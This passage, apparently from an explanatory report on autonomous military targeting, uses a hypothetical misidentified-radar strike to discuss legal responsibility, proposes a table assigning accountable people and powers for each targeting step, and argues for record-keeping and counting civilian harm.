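Suppose a looser rule was in force, Aircraft 4 fired without contact, and the radar belonged to the airfield. The laws of war place obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. The state would be responsible because it answers for what its armed forces do, whatever they use, so any gap in accountability would concern individuals. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN expert group, said some governments want new rules to close what they see as such a gap, according to ThePrint.

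In this case, each person has a partial excuse. The commander permitted attacks on missile radars, not airfields. The pilot never received the notice. The engineers had reported the software's error rate, and the official who approved the aircraft had accepted that rate, assuming a pilot would be watching.

Even if a person approves every target, that person may not be solely to blame for a mistake. The Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado had followed procedures, and punishing them would not have fixed their training or the software. It would be fairer to name, before the flight, a person responsible for each step and to give that person the power to do the job.

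| Step | Responsible person | What that person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The official who approved the recognition software | Forbid its use in conditions where nobody has tested it |
| Choice of target | The mission commander | Set and change the types of target, the area and the period |
| Permission | The supervisor, or the commander for attacks permitted in advance | See the evidence and refuse |
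| Release | The engineer who certified the weapon controls | Block any release without a valid permission |

Naming someone in this table means little if they lacked the power listed in the last column. A pilot who has three seconds to veto an attack on an unfamiliar signal shouldn't be blamed for the commander's decision to rely on so short a veto.

Investigators also need records, and the Senate committee's draft would require weapons to keep the data and logic behind their choice of targets. For Aircraft 4, that means storing the radar signal, the 80% estimate, the software version, the permission and the time of each message. The aircraft should send a copy whenever the link works, since an enemy may shoot it down before it returns.

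Even a complete record shows only how the software classified the target, so someone must also establish what the missile actually hit. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the British Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. A ministry that doesn't count wrong attacks can't learn how often its software causes them, or tell commanders whether the software is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.
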